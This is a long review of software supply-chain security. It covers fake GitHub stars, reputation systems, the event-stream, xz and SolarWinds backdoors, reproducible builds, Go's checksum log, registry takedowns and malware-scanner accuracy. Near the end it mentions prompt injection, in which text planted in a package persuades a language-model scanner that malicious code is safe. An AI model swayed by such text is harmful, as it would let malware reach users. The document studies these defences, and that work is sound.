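Only 13% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and people don't always choose the way they say they do. Mujahid and colleagues therefore also examined 2,527 packages. The packages that many others depended on tended to have more downloads, more stars and longer documentation. But every project that adopts a package also adds to its downloads, so this doesn't prove that downloads influenced anyone's choice.

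*Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023) summarises an earlier survey of 115 developers, which also found that active maintenance and community opinion mattered. In *Trusting code in the wild*, 51% of the Rust developers took contributors' reputation into account when deciding how to review a dependency.

### Stars and downloads

Popularity is hard to measure even when nobody cheats. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) found that most measures of popularity on npm were not strongly correlated, so a package can look popular by one measure and obscure by another.

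Stars are also for sale, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same projects within a month of one another.

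Researchers found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to get them. These repositories made up 16.66% of all those that received at least 50 stars in July 2024. About 90% of them later disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Their names suggest that most were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

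Only 229 of the repositories had published packages to a registry, and about 70% of those packages had no other open-source package depending on them. Fake stars therefore seem more dangerous to people who download programs directly from GitHub than to people who install packages.

It's also unclear how much fake popularity helps a package attract downloads. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages and asked acquaintances to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of those packages. Over the next five months they found no significant effect on downloads. In a second experiment they used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and this didn't attract more downloads from other people either.

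The experiments used small doses and could rule out only large effects. An attacker might also need only one victim, if it were the right company. He and colleagues did find that fake stars were followed by a small increase in real ones for up to two months. That increase was about a fifth of the one that followed real stars, and afterwards the repositories tended to gain fewer stars.

Download counts are easy to inflate too. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) points to an existing tool for doing this on npm. People can even fake the number of packages that depend on a project, by publishing many packages that list it as a dependency. The tea project is a scheme for rewarding open-source projects with cryptocurrency. Most of the projects that its trial version ranked as having the greatest impact later disappeared from npm or were replaced by a security placeholder.

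Genuine popularity can also mislead, because an attacker gains more by compromising a package that more people install. The downloads that made axios look safe, for example, were real.

### Security scores

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, launched Scorecard in November 2020 to score projects' security automatically. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes 18 practices that the tool scored from 0 to 10, including reviewing code and keeping the project maintained. The overall score is a weighted average, with a weight of 10 for critical practices and 2.5 for low-risk ones. A project that scored 10 on one critical practice and 0 on one low-risk practice would therefore get 8 overall instead of the 5 that a simple average would give.

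A high score is evidence of habits that should reduce mistakes and make some takeovers harder. It's difficult to confirm this by counting known flaws, as *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) does, because more people may look for flaws in a popular project and so report more of them. Even a perfect predictor of accidental flaws would not show whether a maintainer was honest.

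Scorecard also examines the project's GitHub repository, so a malicious release uploaded straight to npm or PyPI with a stolen token doesn't change the score. A newer proposal, *DCI* (2026), rates packages on security, code quality, comments and licensing without running them, in case they are malicious. Malware with clean, well-commented code could presumably score well on several of these measures.

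### The case for reputation

New packages are much riskier than established ones. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) ran a malware detector on 8,249 new PyPI packages over three months and flagged 233, or 2.8%. Of these, 219 were previously unknown, and PyPI confirmed and removed all 219. Toda and Mori put the total number of packages on PyPI at nearly 640,000. If 2.8% of those turned malicious every three months, that would be about 18,000 cases, far more than anyone has reported. Avoiding packages with no history is therefore sensible, but it doesn't protect against takeovers of the most widely used packages.

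Popularity can also help catch misspelt names. *SpellBound* (2020) flags little-used packages whose names resemble those of popular ones. About 3% of packages on npm and PyPI matched. But many legitimate npm packages have similar names, so a match is only a reason to look more closely.

The best measurements come from systems that judge downloaded programs rather than packages. Microsoft's SmartScreen identifies a file by its hash and checks whether other people have downloaded it without signs of harm. It also checks the reputation of the certificate used to sign the file. If the file and certificate are unfamiliar, Windows may warn the user before running the program.

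Microsoft's *SmartScreen® Application Reputation in IE9* reports that when people saw such a warning about a malicious program, they deleted the program or chose not to run it 95% of the time. In one attack with hundreds of thousands of downloads, the warnings appeared immediately, while antivirus programs and lists of bad web addresses took more than 11 hours to catch up. These are Microsoft's own figures, from a post of about 2011 promoting the feature.

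Google tested a similar system, CAMP, on about 200 million Chrome users in 2012. Chrome sent Google details such as a file's hash, signature and web address, but not the file itself. Rajab, Ballard and colleagues (2013) report in *CAMP* that the system caught about 70% of malware and wrongly flagged 1–2% of the harmless files it checked. These percentages are approximate because Google measured them against the results of another of its malware detectors, which also made mistakes.

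CAMP worked because criminals, who have more reason than legitimate publishers to change websites, kept changing their sites and files to avoid detection. Neither the sites nor the files had time to build up a good reputation. Of the websites that offered unfamiliar files one day, 74% no longer appeared in the system's requests the next.

### False alarms

An error rate of 1% can still produce many false alarms. CAMP handled at least eight million requests a day, mostly for harmless files, so a 1% error rate would mean roughly 80,000 mistaken warnings a day. In Microsoft's early data, 25–70% of the programs that triggered a warning on a given day were later confirmed to be malware.

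Much of the burden falls on small developers. Microsoft says a new program may need several weeks and hundreds of installations before the warnings stop. A small publisher complained on Microsoft Q&A (2026) that warnings had continued for more than four months after it renewed its certificate, although the old certificate had a good reputation and antivirus programs found nothing wrong. abareplace (2026) asked for help with similar warnings in *SmartScreen false positives*, and someone suggested hiring 100 or more people to download the program and report it as safe.

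Software from large companies can trigger false alarms too. text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024) describes a warning that a Microsoft employee saw when downloading Adobe's Acrobat installer. Adobe had added different data to each copy, so each had a different hash. A strict setting on the employee's computer also made Windows treat the file as unsigned, so SmartScreen could not use Adobe's reputation.

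An unsigned Windows program loses its SmartScreen reputation whenever the file changes. But on a registry such as npm, stars and total downloads stay with the project, so a malicious release benefits from the popularity of earlier releases. Signed Windows programs have a similar weakness, because a new file can inherit the reputation of its publisher's certificate.

### event-stream, 2018

event-stream, an npm package for processing data as it arrives, had more than 2,000 stars and 3,931 packages depending on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 npm packages and hadn't used this one for years. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018) quotes Tarr's explanation that a stranger had emailed asking to take over its maintenance, "so I gave it to him."

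In a longer account, *statement on event-stream compromise*, dominictarr (2018) explained that the stranger had seemed to be trying to help and that npm authors commonly shared publishing rights. He was responsible for maintaining the package but earned no money from it. He suggested that people who depend on a package should pay its maintainers or help maintain it.

Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) traces what happened next. The new maintainer used the name right9ctrl.

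1. On 4 and 5 September, right9ctrl made some harmless improvements and published version 3.3.5.
2. On 9 September, right9ctrl published version 3.3.6, which added a dependency called flatmap-stream. It was harmless at the time.
3. A week later, right9ctrl removed flatmap-stream and published version 4.0.0. The newest code now looked clean, but projects that accepted only version 3 releases could still install 3.3.6.
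4. On 5 October a malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared, and new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 began to include it.

event-stream's previous release had been two years earlier. Someone who judged packages by recent activity would have thought it was in better shape after the takeover than before.

The malicious code was encrypted in a file that looked like test data. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code tried to decrypt itself using the description of the project installing it. Decryption worked only for Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, so the code did nothing on most developers' machines. Inside Copay, it stole the keys to wallets holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

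The malware used an outdated encryption function, which triggered a warning in another program, nodemon. A programmer reported the warning on 29 October, and others took about three weeks to trace it to an attack. npm removed the malicious package on 26 November, after about eight million downloads. Snyk thinks the attack could have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

### xz Utils, 2021–2024

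xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the number of Debian and Ubuntu packages that used it at nearly 30,000. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

In late 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending small improvements to xz. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) found nothing known to be malicious in the first contributions. In 2022 other people, including someone using the name Jigar Kumar, pressured Collin over the project's slow progress. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that Tan would have a bigger role in future. Many people suspect that Kumar was working with Tan, but nobody has proved it publicly.

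Tan was adding code without Collin's involvement by December 2022. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Tan first built a release alone in March 2023. That July, Tan switched off a feature in the version of xz that Google's automated bug-finding service tested, which made the later backdoor harder to spot. Tan gained control of the project's website in January 2024.

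Tan released the backdoored version 5.6.0 on 24 February. The malicious code was in files that looked like test data for the compression software. Reviewers had little reason to suspect them, because people can't read such files and some are damaged on purpose to test error handling. The release archive also contained a build script that differed from the public source code. During a build, the script extracted the malicious code and added it to liblzma, the project's compression library. Rebuilding xz from the same archive would have produced the same backdoor.

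The backdoor targeted sshd, a program that lets people log in to a server remotely. On some Linux distributions, sshd loaded liblzma indirectly, which let the backdoor alter how sshd checked keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without a valid login.

In early March the backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that finds memory problems. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) records that two of the test files changed soon afterwards, and version 5.6.1 came out on 9 March.

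Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, discovered the attack by accident. While testing PostgreSQL's performance on a development version of Debian, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He remembered the Valgrind errors, investigated and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoor had reached development versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most of their users ran.

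By then Tan had written more than 500 patches across several projects. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) notes that Tan was a trusted publisher, so a signature on the release would have been genuine. It suggests requiring approval from two of three parties, such as the maintainer, someone from a Linux distribution and an independent auditor. Tan would then have needed to deceive or compromise at least one other person. But a second approval would have helped only if the person giving it had examined the test files and the build script closely.

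Participants in the government meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) wanted to know who helped develop the software they used. Knowing Tan's real name might have deterred the attack or helped investigators afterwards. But a real name doesn't reveal what someone plans to do, and Marak Squires sabotaged colors and faker under his real name.

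## What do reproducible builds and public logs catch?

Rebuilding a program from its published source can expose malicious code added during the build. A public log can expose a server that gives one user a different file from everyone else. Neither can show that the source code is safe. Debian can now reproduce about 97% of the packages planned for its next release, but no well-known attack seems to have been discovered through a rebuild that didn't match.

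### SolarWinds

Most people install software that somebody else has built from source code, and the built file may contain code that the source does not. The attack on SolarWinds exploited this gap. The company sold Orion, a program that much of the US federal government used to manage its networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders added harmless test code to an Orion update in October 2019 and were inserting a backdoor by February 2020.

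CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyzes the malware they left on a SolarWinds build server:

1. The malware watched for the program that compiled Orion.
2. When compilation started, the malware replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor.
3. When compilation finished, it put the original file back and deleted its temporary copy, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Anyone who read the source before or after a build would have found nothing wrong. The malware also had safeguards against build errors, which might have alerted the developers. SolarWinds then signed the build and sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

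A second build of Orion from the same source would have produced a file without the backdoor, as long as it ran on a clean machine and not the infected server. Customers couldn't run this test themselves because Orion's source code was not public.

### How rebuilding works, and why honest builds differ

A build is reproducible if independent parties who repeat it from the same source, with the same tools and instructions, get exactly the same file. When Debian builds a package, it records the tools and their versions in a file. A program called rebuilderd uses that record to rebuild the package under the same conditions and compares the result with the one Debian distributes.

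Many builds fail a bit-for-bit comparison even though nobody tampered with them. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) sorts 422 causes of such failures that Debian's developers had documented. Timestamps accounted for 30%. Another 17% involved randomness, such as files going into an archive in a different order each time, and 16% involved paths, because some compilers include the name of the build folder in the finished program.

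Many of these problems have simple fixes. For example, a build can take its date from a fixed setting instead of the clock, or sort its files before packing them. The alternative, called normalising, is to leave the build alone and remove known harmless differences from both files before comparing them. Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) tried this in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java* on 12,283 Java files that had failed to match. An existing tool reconciled 9.48% of them, and an improved version 26.89%. They warn that a careless rule could also remove a difference that matters.

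Even a perfect match doesn't rule out Thompson's attack, because everyone may have rebuilt the program with the same compromised compiler.

### How much software can be reproduced

*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives figures for Debian, and Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, reports on IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 past versions of the collection used by the package manager Nix. For *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tested recent releases of popular Python packages with two rebuilding tools.

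| Software | Date of software or test | Identical when rebuilt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release (standard PCs) | May 2026 | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian 13 (standard PCs) | May 2026 | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Arch Linux | November 2023 | 75.8% | Drexel and colleagues |
| Nix packages | 2017–2023 | 69–91% | Malka and colleagues |
| IzzyOnDroid apps | June 2026 | 66.7% | Reproducible Builds |
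| Python packages, of those that could be rebuilt | 2026 | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool | Dietrich and White |

These rates measure somewhat different things. Levsen's figures come from repeating Debian's own build as closely as possible. Debian also runs a harsher test that varies the build conditions, which helps find the causes of differences but is weaker evidence about the files people install. Malka and colleagues downloaded the tools for each build from Nix's own servers, so they tested the last step of each build and not the tools behind it. They rebuilt over 99% of the packages, though not all identically, and embedded dates caused about 15% of the mismatches.

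The Python figures make Python look better than it is, because many releases couldn't be rebuilt at all. Dietrich and White started with 12,180 releases and excluded those containing compiled code, leaving 10,449. One tool rebuilt 68.0% of these and the other 56.5%. Only about 11% of the 10,449 were identical with either tool. A common obstacle was working out which version of the source a release had come from. For one release of the freezegun package, a tool followed the signed provenance attestation to the source from just before the developers updated the version number, so it built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2.

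An installer that rejected every mismatch would therefore reject most of PyPI. Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores harmless differences, such as which version of a standard build tool made the package. Among rebuilds whose Python source matched the published package, the program accepted 60.2% from one rebuild tool and 78.9% from the other. Somebody would still have to examine the remaining 2,372 and 1,167 releases, respectively.

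Google's OSS Rebuild applies the same approach to public registries. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, explains that Google works out how to build a package, rebuilds it, normalises both copies and publishes a signed attestation if they match. Maintainers don't have to do anything, and can publish from a laptop. At its launch in July 2025, the service covered thousands of packages from PyPI, npm and crates.io. If a package contains code that isn't in its public repository, Google doesn't issue an attestation. But many legitimate packages also lack one, so a missing attestation is weak evidence of an attack.

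### Does Debian block packages it can't reproduce?

In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian now blocks new packages from "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable release, unless somebody has reproduced them. Debian also blocks updates to packages already in testing if the new version is no longer reproducible.

The rule leaves gaps. Levsen's slides show that older packages that were never reproducible can stay, and Gevers invited developers to request exceptions. One important exception is the Linux kernel, for which Debian has ignored the check since 27 June. Security updates are also harder to reproduce. For Debian 13, their reproducibility rate was 82.7%, although only 15 source packages had failed.

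Debian runs the check before a package reaches most users. People can run a separate program that lists the unreproducible packages installed on their own machine. When Levsen ran it, it listed 60 out of 2,268 packages.

### Has a rebuild ever caught an attack?

There is no well-documented case of anyone discovering an attack on widely used software because a rebuild didn't match. Dietrich and White found thousands of mismatches in Python packages but did not treat them as signs of attack. In a later talk, Suozzo said OSS Rebuild had turned up many "objectionable" things, but that it was hard to tell these from truly bad ones at a large scale.

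This is partly because the checks are new. Debian didn't start comparing rebuilt packages with the ones it distributes until 2024. Attacks on the build are also less common than attacks that use stolen passwords or misspelt package names. Even so, reproducible builds are not a proven way to catch attackers.

They can still prevent an attack if somebody compares the files before people install them. Drexel and colleagues name three projects that check each release before publishing it: Bitcoin Core, Tor Browser and the Android app of WireGuard, a program for private network connections. Debian's new rule has a similar effect for the packages it covers.

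Reproducible builds may deter attackers, but nobody has measured this effect. If other people rebuild the same program, an attacker who tampers with one build server risks exposure unless they compromise all the others too. Bitcoin Core's developers adopted reproducible builds in 2011 so that users could check that nobody had altered the program to steal their money. Such checks work only if people actually rebuild the programs, and Drexel and colleagues found few independent parties doing so.

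The best-documented benefit is finding ordinary mistakes. While checking Arch Linux, Drexel and colleagues found a security-relevant packaging error in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains certificates for websites. They also fixed the cause of mismatches in fwupd, which updates the built-in software in hardware devices. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed through Debian's testing.

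### Would reproducible builds have stopped xz?

Sharma and colleagues use the xz backdoor as an example of an attack that reproducible builds can prevent. They argue that the backdoor was in the official release archive but not in the repository, so a user who compared the two could be sure of tampering. This is only partly right, because the repository lacked only the script that activated the backdoor. The result therefore depends on what one compares:

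| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Debian's xz package and a rebuild from the release archive | They match, and both contain the backdoor |
| The release archive and the repository | They differ, and the malicious script is one of the differences |
| Debian's xz package and a build from the repository | They differ, because the repository lacks the script that activates the backdoor |

The first comparison is the usual test of a reproducible package, and xz passed it. Suozzo described the compromised package as "fully reproducible".

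The second comparison could have exposed the attack, but a difference would not have proved tampering, because release archives often include files that developers generated from the repository, such as build scripts. Imtiaz and Williams found that a fifth of package updates contained files missing from the repository. Someone would have had to read the differences closely enough to notice one bad script among the harmless ones.

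Jia Tan could also have put the script in the repository. All three comparisons would then have shown only innocent differences. The script would have been more visible there, but Tan, as a maintainer, could have added it without anyone else's approval.

### Watching what a program does

After xz, Google began recording what happens during a build as well as comparing the results. Its OSS Rebuild runs the build in a sandbox, logs everything it downloads, and records which programs start and which files they read and write. Suozzo gave two signs that would have stood out in the xz build. The build read test files even though the tests were switched off, which earlier versions had never done. `head`, a command that prints the beginning of a file, also wrote a piece of compiled code, which should only come from a compiler.

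These rules are easy to write in hindsight, as Suozzo acknowledged. A more general method is to compare each build with the previous version's, because build steps usually change little between releases. An attacker who knew the rules could presumably make the malicious steps look more like a normal build.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, look for backdoors in the finished program instead. Their tool, Lily, uses fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. For each input, Lily records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if two things are true:

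- The new version makes a combination of requests that it never makes on a collection of inputs saved from earlier tests.
- The old version doesn't make that combination when given the same input.

The first condition prevents alarms about new features that the program uses routinely, and the second prevents alarms about odd behaviour that was already there. In 2011, attackers added a backdoor to the file server vsFTPd. It gave full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)". Lily found an input that triggered the backdoor and narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven for a person to read.

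In ten-minute trials, Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on individual code changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless changes and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. At the rate for releases, a distribution checking 1,000 harmless releases would have to investigate about 43 alarms. Most of the backdoors were artificial, but Lily also detected recreations of three real attacks, on the file servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD and the programming language PHP.

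Kokkonis and colleagues did not test Lily on xz, which would have been much harder. That backdoor acted only on input made with the attacker's private key, and a fuzzer would practically never guess such an input. Fuzzing also fails to run much of a program's code. In a sample of 337 code changes, it reached on average only 32% of the changed lines it could in principle have reached. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that code a fuzzer can't reach may itself attract attention, which might explain why Tan switched off part of xz's automated testing.

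### Go's public log

A lockfile can't protect the first download of a package. The programming language Go checks that download against a public list of hashes called the Checksum Database. Cox and Valsorda (2019), who proposed it, defined a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads".

Go packages mostly come from websites such as GitHub, where an author can change the files behind a version number. The first time anyone requests a version, Go's checksum database fetches it and records its hash. For every later user, the `go` command checks the downloaded files against that hash and stops if they don't match. It also stops if it gets no response from the database, so an attacker can't avoid the check by blocking the connection. The check is on by default, and authors don't need to manage any keys.

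Google runs the database, so users also need a way to detect cheating by Google or by someone who has broken into its servers. The database is therefore an append-only log, so the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The server hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. It signs that final hash, which would change if any entry did.

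A user can verify one entry without downloading the whole log, because the calculation needs only one neighbouring hash at each level of the hash tree. In a log of a million entries, that is about 20 hashes. The `go` command also stores the last signed hash it received and checks that the current log contains everything in the earlier one.

A dishonest server could still keep a separate, false log for one victim, but it would have to show that log to the victim every time and to nobody else. One slip would make the victim's `go` command fail and leave cryptographic proof of the deception. Users can make this harder by downloading through another organisation's server and comparing the logs they each see.

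The log only records what happened, so somebody has to look for suspicious entries. Authors can check that the hash of each release matches the code they wrote and notice a release they didn't make. agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes an outside check that a programmer has run since 2020. The check looks for signs that the database has given out inconsistent information or more than one hash for the same version.

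The same programmer now rebuilds Go's own compiler and tools, which the `go` command can download and run automatically. The hashes of these files are in the log too. By October 2025, all 2,672 versions since Go 1.21.0 had matched, after the programmer allowed for Apple signatures and one release that Google had built with the wrong setting. To guard against Thompson's attack, the programmer built the first compiler in the chain with two unrelated C compilers on two operating systems and got identical results. These results are unusually strong evidence that the downloads correspond to their source, but it's less clear whether the log has stopped an attack.

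### The malicious version that stayed in the record

*Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a case in which a fixed record helped an attacker. BoltDB is a popular Go database package at `github.com/boltdb/bolt`. In 2021 somebody published a copy at `github.com/boltdb-go/bolt` with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on any machine using it.

Google's mirror, from which the `go` command downloads packages by default, saved the malicious version in November 2021. The attacker then changed the version label on GitHub to point to harmless code, so people who inspected the package there saw nothing wrong while the mirror kept serving the backdoor. Nobody reported this for more than three years. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) now lists every version of the package as malicious.

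The log worked as designed and ensured that everyone got the same files, but those files were malicious from the start. Without a fixed record, people who installed the package after the change would have received the harmless code. But an attacker could then also have let reviewers approve a clean version of a trusted package and replaced it with a malicious one afterwards. Boychenko concludes that fixed versions are still better for security overall.

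Valsorda argues in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* that the weak point was GitHub's website, which has no connection to Go's log and can show different code from what users install. The article recommends reading the files that the `go` command has downloaded and checked, and includes a line of instructions telling AI coding agents to do the same.

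## Does policing by the registry stop malicious packages?

Registries now remove most reported malware within a day and block some before anyone can install it. But a popular malicious package can be downloaded more than 100,000 times before the registry acts, and an obscure one can stay online for years if nobody reports it. Automatic scanners help, but at npm's scale even a good one can raise more false alarms than real ones.

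### What registries do

PyPI relies heavily on outsiders to find malware. Security researchers scan new packages and report suspicious ones through a special channel, and any logged-in user can report a package from its web page. PyPI's administrators can then quarantine the project, which keeps people from installing it while somebody checks it.

In December 2024, PyPI was planning to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports (PyPI, 2024). It considered requiring more than one trusted reporter, to make it harder to abuse the system to take a legitimate package offline. The automatic system was working by March 2026, when it quarantined telnyx 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, according to PyPI. LiteLLM's quarantine three days earlier had taken 1 hour 12 minutes. Automation may not save time if it has to wait for several reports of the same package.

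Registries also police names. PyPI flags new projects whose names look like misspellings of existing ones. When npm removes a malicious package, it leaves a harmless placeholder under the same name, which should stop another attacker from taking it. PyPI also checks whether the domains of maintainers' email addresses have expired, because someone who buys an expired domain could use it to reset the maintainer's password.

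Removing a package from the registry doesn't remove every copy. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovered 4,547 malicious versions from mirrors after npm had taken them down. Removal also doesn't clean the machines of people who installed the package, so they need a warning. GitHub, which owns npm, publishes malware advisories for eight package ecosystems and can alert affected projects that have turned alerts on.

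GitHub publishes malware advisories without having a person read each one first. Its *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that a review taking days would help an attacker who is stealing passwords now. To limit the damage from false reports, GitHub publishes nothing from an import that would create too many advisories, and staff can withdraw a whole batch at once. Some reports do turn out to be wrong, and the shared list that GitHub imports has a folder for them.

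Registries can also block malware they have seen before. During the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Blocking known traces works against close copies, but another wave of the worm spread through npm two months later.

### How quickly malware comes down

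PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) reported only that most responses took less than about eight hours. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, who works with a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters. People created more than 130,000 new projects on PyPI in 2025.

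These times start when somebody reports a package, not when the attacker uploads it. The malicious versions of LiteLLM had been online for more than half of their total time before the first report. They averaged about 780 downloads a minute. If downloads came at a steady rate, PyPI would have prevented only about 28,000 of the 119,000 by responding twice as fast.

The MALFEX campaign shows what can happen when nobody reports a package. *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the campaign as apparently the work of one person, who had published on npm since August 2023. The packages infected Windows machines with programs that stole passwords or gave the attacker remote control.

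One package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. It first appeared in July 2024 and could print text in decorative lettering. Its install script ran an example that used a font called Bloody, which triggered hidden code that downloaded a program and ran it invisibly. A second package, function-color, contained no malware but listed function-flag as a dependency. Both were still on npm on 7 October 2026, along with a third malicious package.

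function-flag averaged about 45 downloads a day, some of which probably came from mirrors and security scanners, so few people had a chance to notice it. In more than two years it had less than a third as many downloads as the malicious LiteLLM versions had in two and a half hours. PyPI's quick response therefore didn't prevent the larger exposure, although a slower one would have made it much worse.

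### How accurate malware scanners are

Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools for detecting malicious npm packages, some of them in several versions. They collected 6,420 malicious package versions from research datasets and mirrors, after three experts had weeded out 1,367 that didn't seem malicious. For harmless examples they used 7,288 of npm's most downloaded packages. These were some of the results, with false-alarm rates worked out from the published figures:

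| Tool | What it looks for | Malware detected | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (without running the code) | Any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| OSSGadget | Suspicious text patterns | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| IntelGuard | Similarity to known malware, judged by a language model | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Suspicious install scripts, links and data flows | 89.9% | 2.5% |
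| GENIE | Strong evidence of data theft and similar behaviour | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Malicious code, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 0.7% |

The tools differ so much because malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. A build tool may run shell commands to start another program, just as malware does. Packj flags both, and OSSGadget also flagged packages for mentioning curl in their instructions. GENIE avoids such mistakes, but one of its rules for detecting data theft applies only when a package sends at least three kinds of system information to the same web address, so an attacker who steals one or two gets past that rule.

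Scanners can also go out of date. One tool trained on earlier malware detected 87% of the malicious packages published in 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Attackers' code had become shorter and simpler rather than more sophisticated, so it looked more like ordinary code. In 21% of the malicious packages, the attack was entirely in the install scripts, with no malicious JavaScript in any file.

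In about 80% of the malicious packages, the attackers made no attempt to hide what the code did. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of scanning before publication. If so, detection rates may fall once registries block more uploads, because attackers will have more reason to disguise their code.

The results have other limits. The experts confirmed that a package was malicious by examining places that GuardDog or OSSGadget had flagged, which may have favoured those tools. The test also used malware that somebody had already found, so it doesn't measure how well the tools would detect something like function-flag before anyone knew about it. But popular packages tend to trigger more false alarms than randomly chosen ones, so the reported false-alarm rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary uploads.

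### Why a small error rate matters

In April 2026 GitHub said that people published over 30,000 packages a day on npm and that hundreds of these contained malicious code. Suppose that 300 out of 30,000 are malicious and that the tools do as well as they did in the test:

| Tool | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj | 296 | 4 | 25,405 | 99% |
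| GuardDog | 270 | 30 | 730 | 73% |
| IntelGuard | 281 | 19 | 440 | 61% |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard, if both must agree | 259 | 41 | 118 | 31% |

In the test, fewer than 2% of IntelGuard's alarms were false, because almost half the packages were malicious. On npm there would be 99 harmless packages for every malicious one, so wrongly flagging even 1.5% of the harmless ones would produce more false alarms than real ones. If checking an alarm took ten minutes, checking IntelGuard's 721 daily alarms would take about 120 hours, or 15 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year.

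The answer also depends on how common malware is. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* cites data from the security company Sonatype suggesting around 46 malicious npm packages a day. At that rate, about nine in ten of IntelGuard's alarms would be false.

Requiring two tools to agree cuts false alarms by about three-quarters but lets twice as much malware through. In April, GitHub had a person confirm each detection before acting. It warned that even a 1% false-alarm rate would otherwise disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

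### Language models as reviewers

IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a published description. SocketAI prompts the model to write a report on the code, then to challenge its own conclusions before giving a verdict. This second step often reversed a correct detection. SocketAI also examined no more than 20 files in each package and took 146 seconds per package, compared with 2.6 for GuardDog. Socket's commercial product may do better than this reconstruction.

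IntelGuard instead searches a collection drawn from more than 8,000 reports on earlier attacks. It gives the model examples of malicious code similar to the code in the new package, explains why they were malicious, and asks the model to compare them with the package. This seems a better way to use a model, though some of the reports may describe malware that was also in the test.

PyGuard, the detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, also gives a model examples to reason from. Its developers first used language models to describe what each step of a program does, such as opening a file or sending data, then searched for sequences of steps that distinguish malicious packages from harmless ones. In their tests, PyGuard was 99.5% accurate and raised two false alarms, compared with about 2,000 for older tools.

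PyGuard's three-month trial on new PyPI packages is more informative because nobody had sorted the packages beforehand. PyGuard flagged 233 packages, and PyPI removed 219 of them as a result. Even if the other 14 were all harmless, the false-alarm rate was below 0.2%. At that rate, npm would get about 50 false alarms a day, which a small team could check. It's harder to say how much malware PyGuard missed, because somebody would have had to examine the thousands of packages it didn't flag.

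Attackers can also adapt to language models. Guo and colleagues measured detection against eight ways of hiding malware, and IntelGuard's detection rate fell to 67% against the most effective one. None of the eight was prompt injection, in which an attacker might add text to a package to convince the model that the code is safe.

### npm's scan before release

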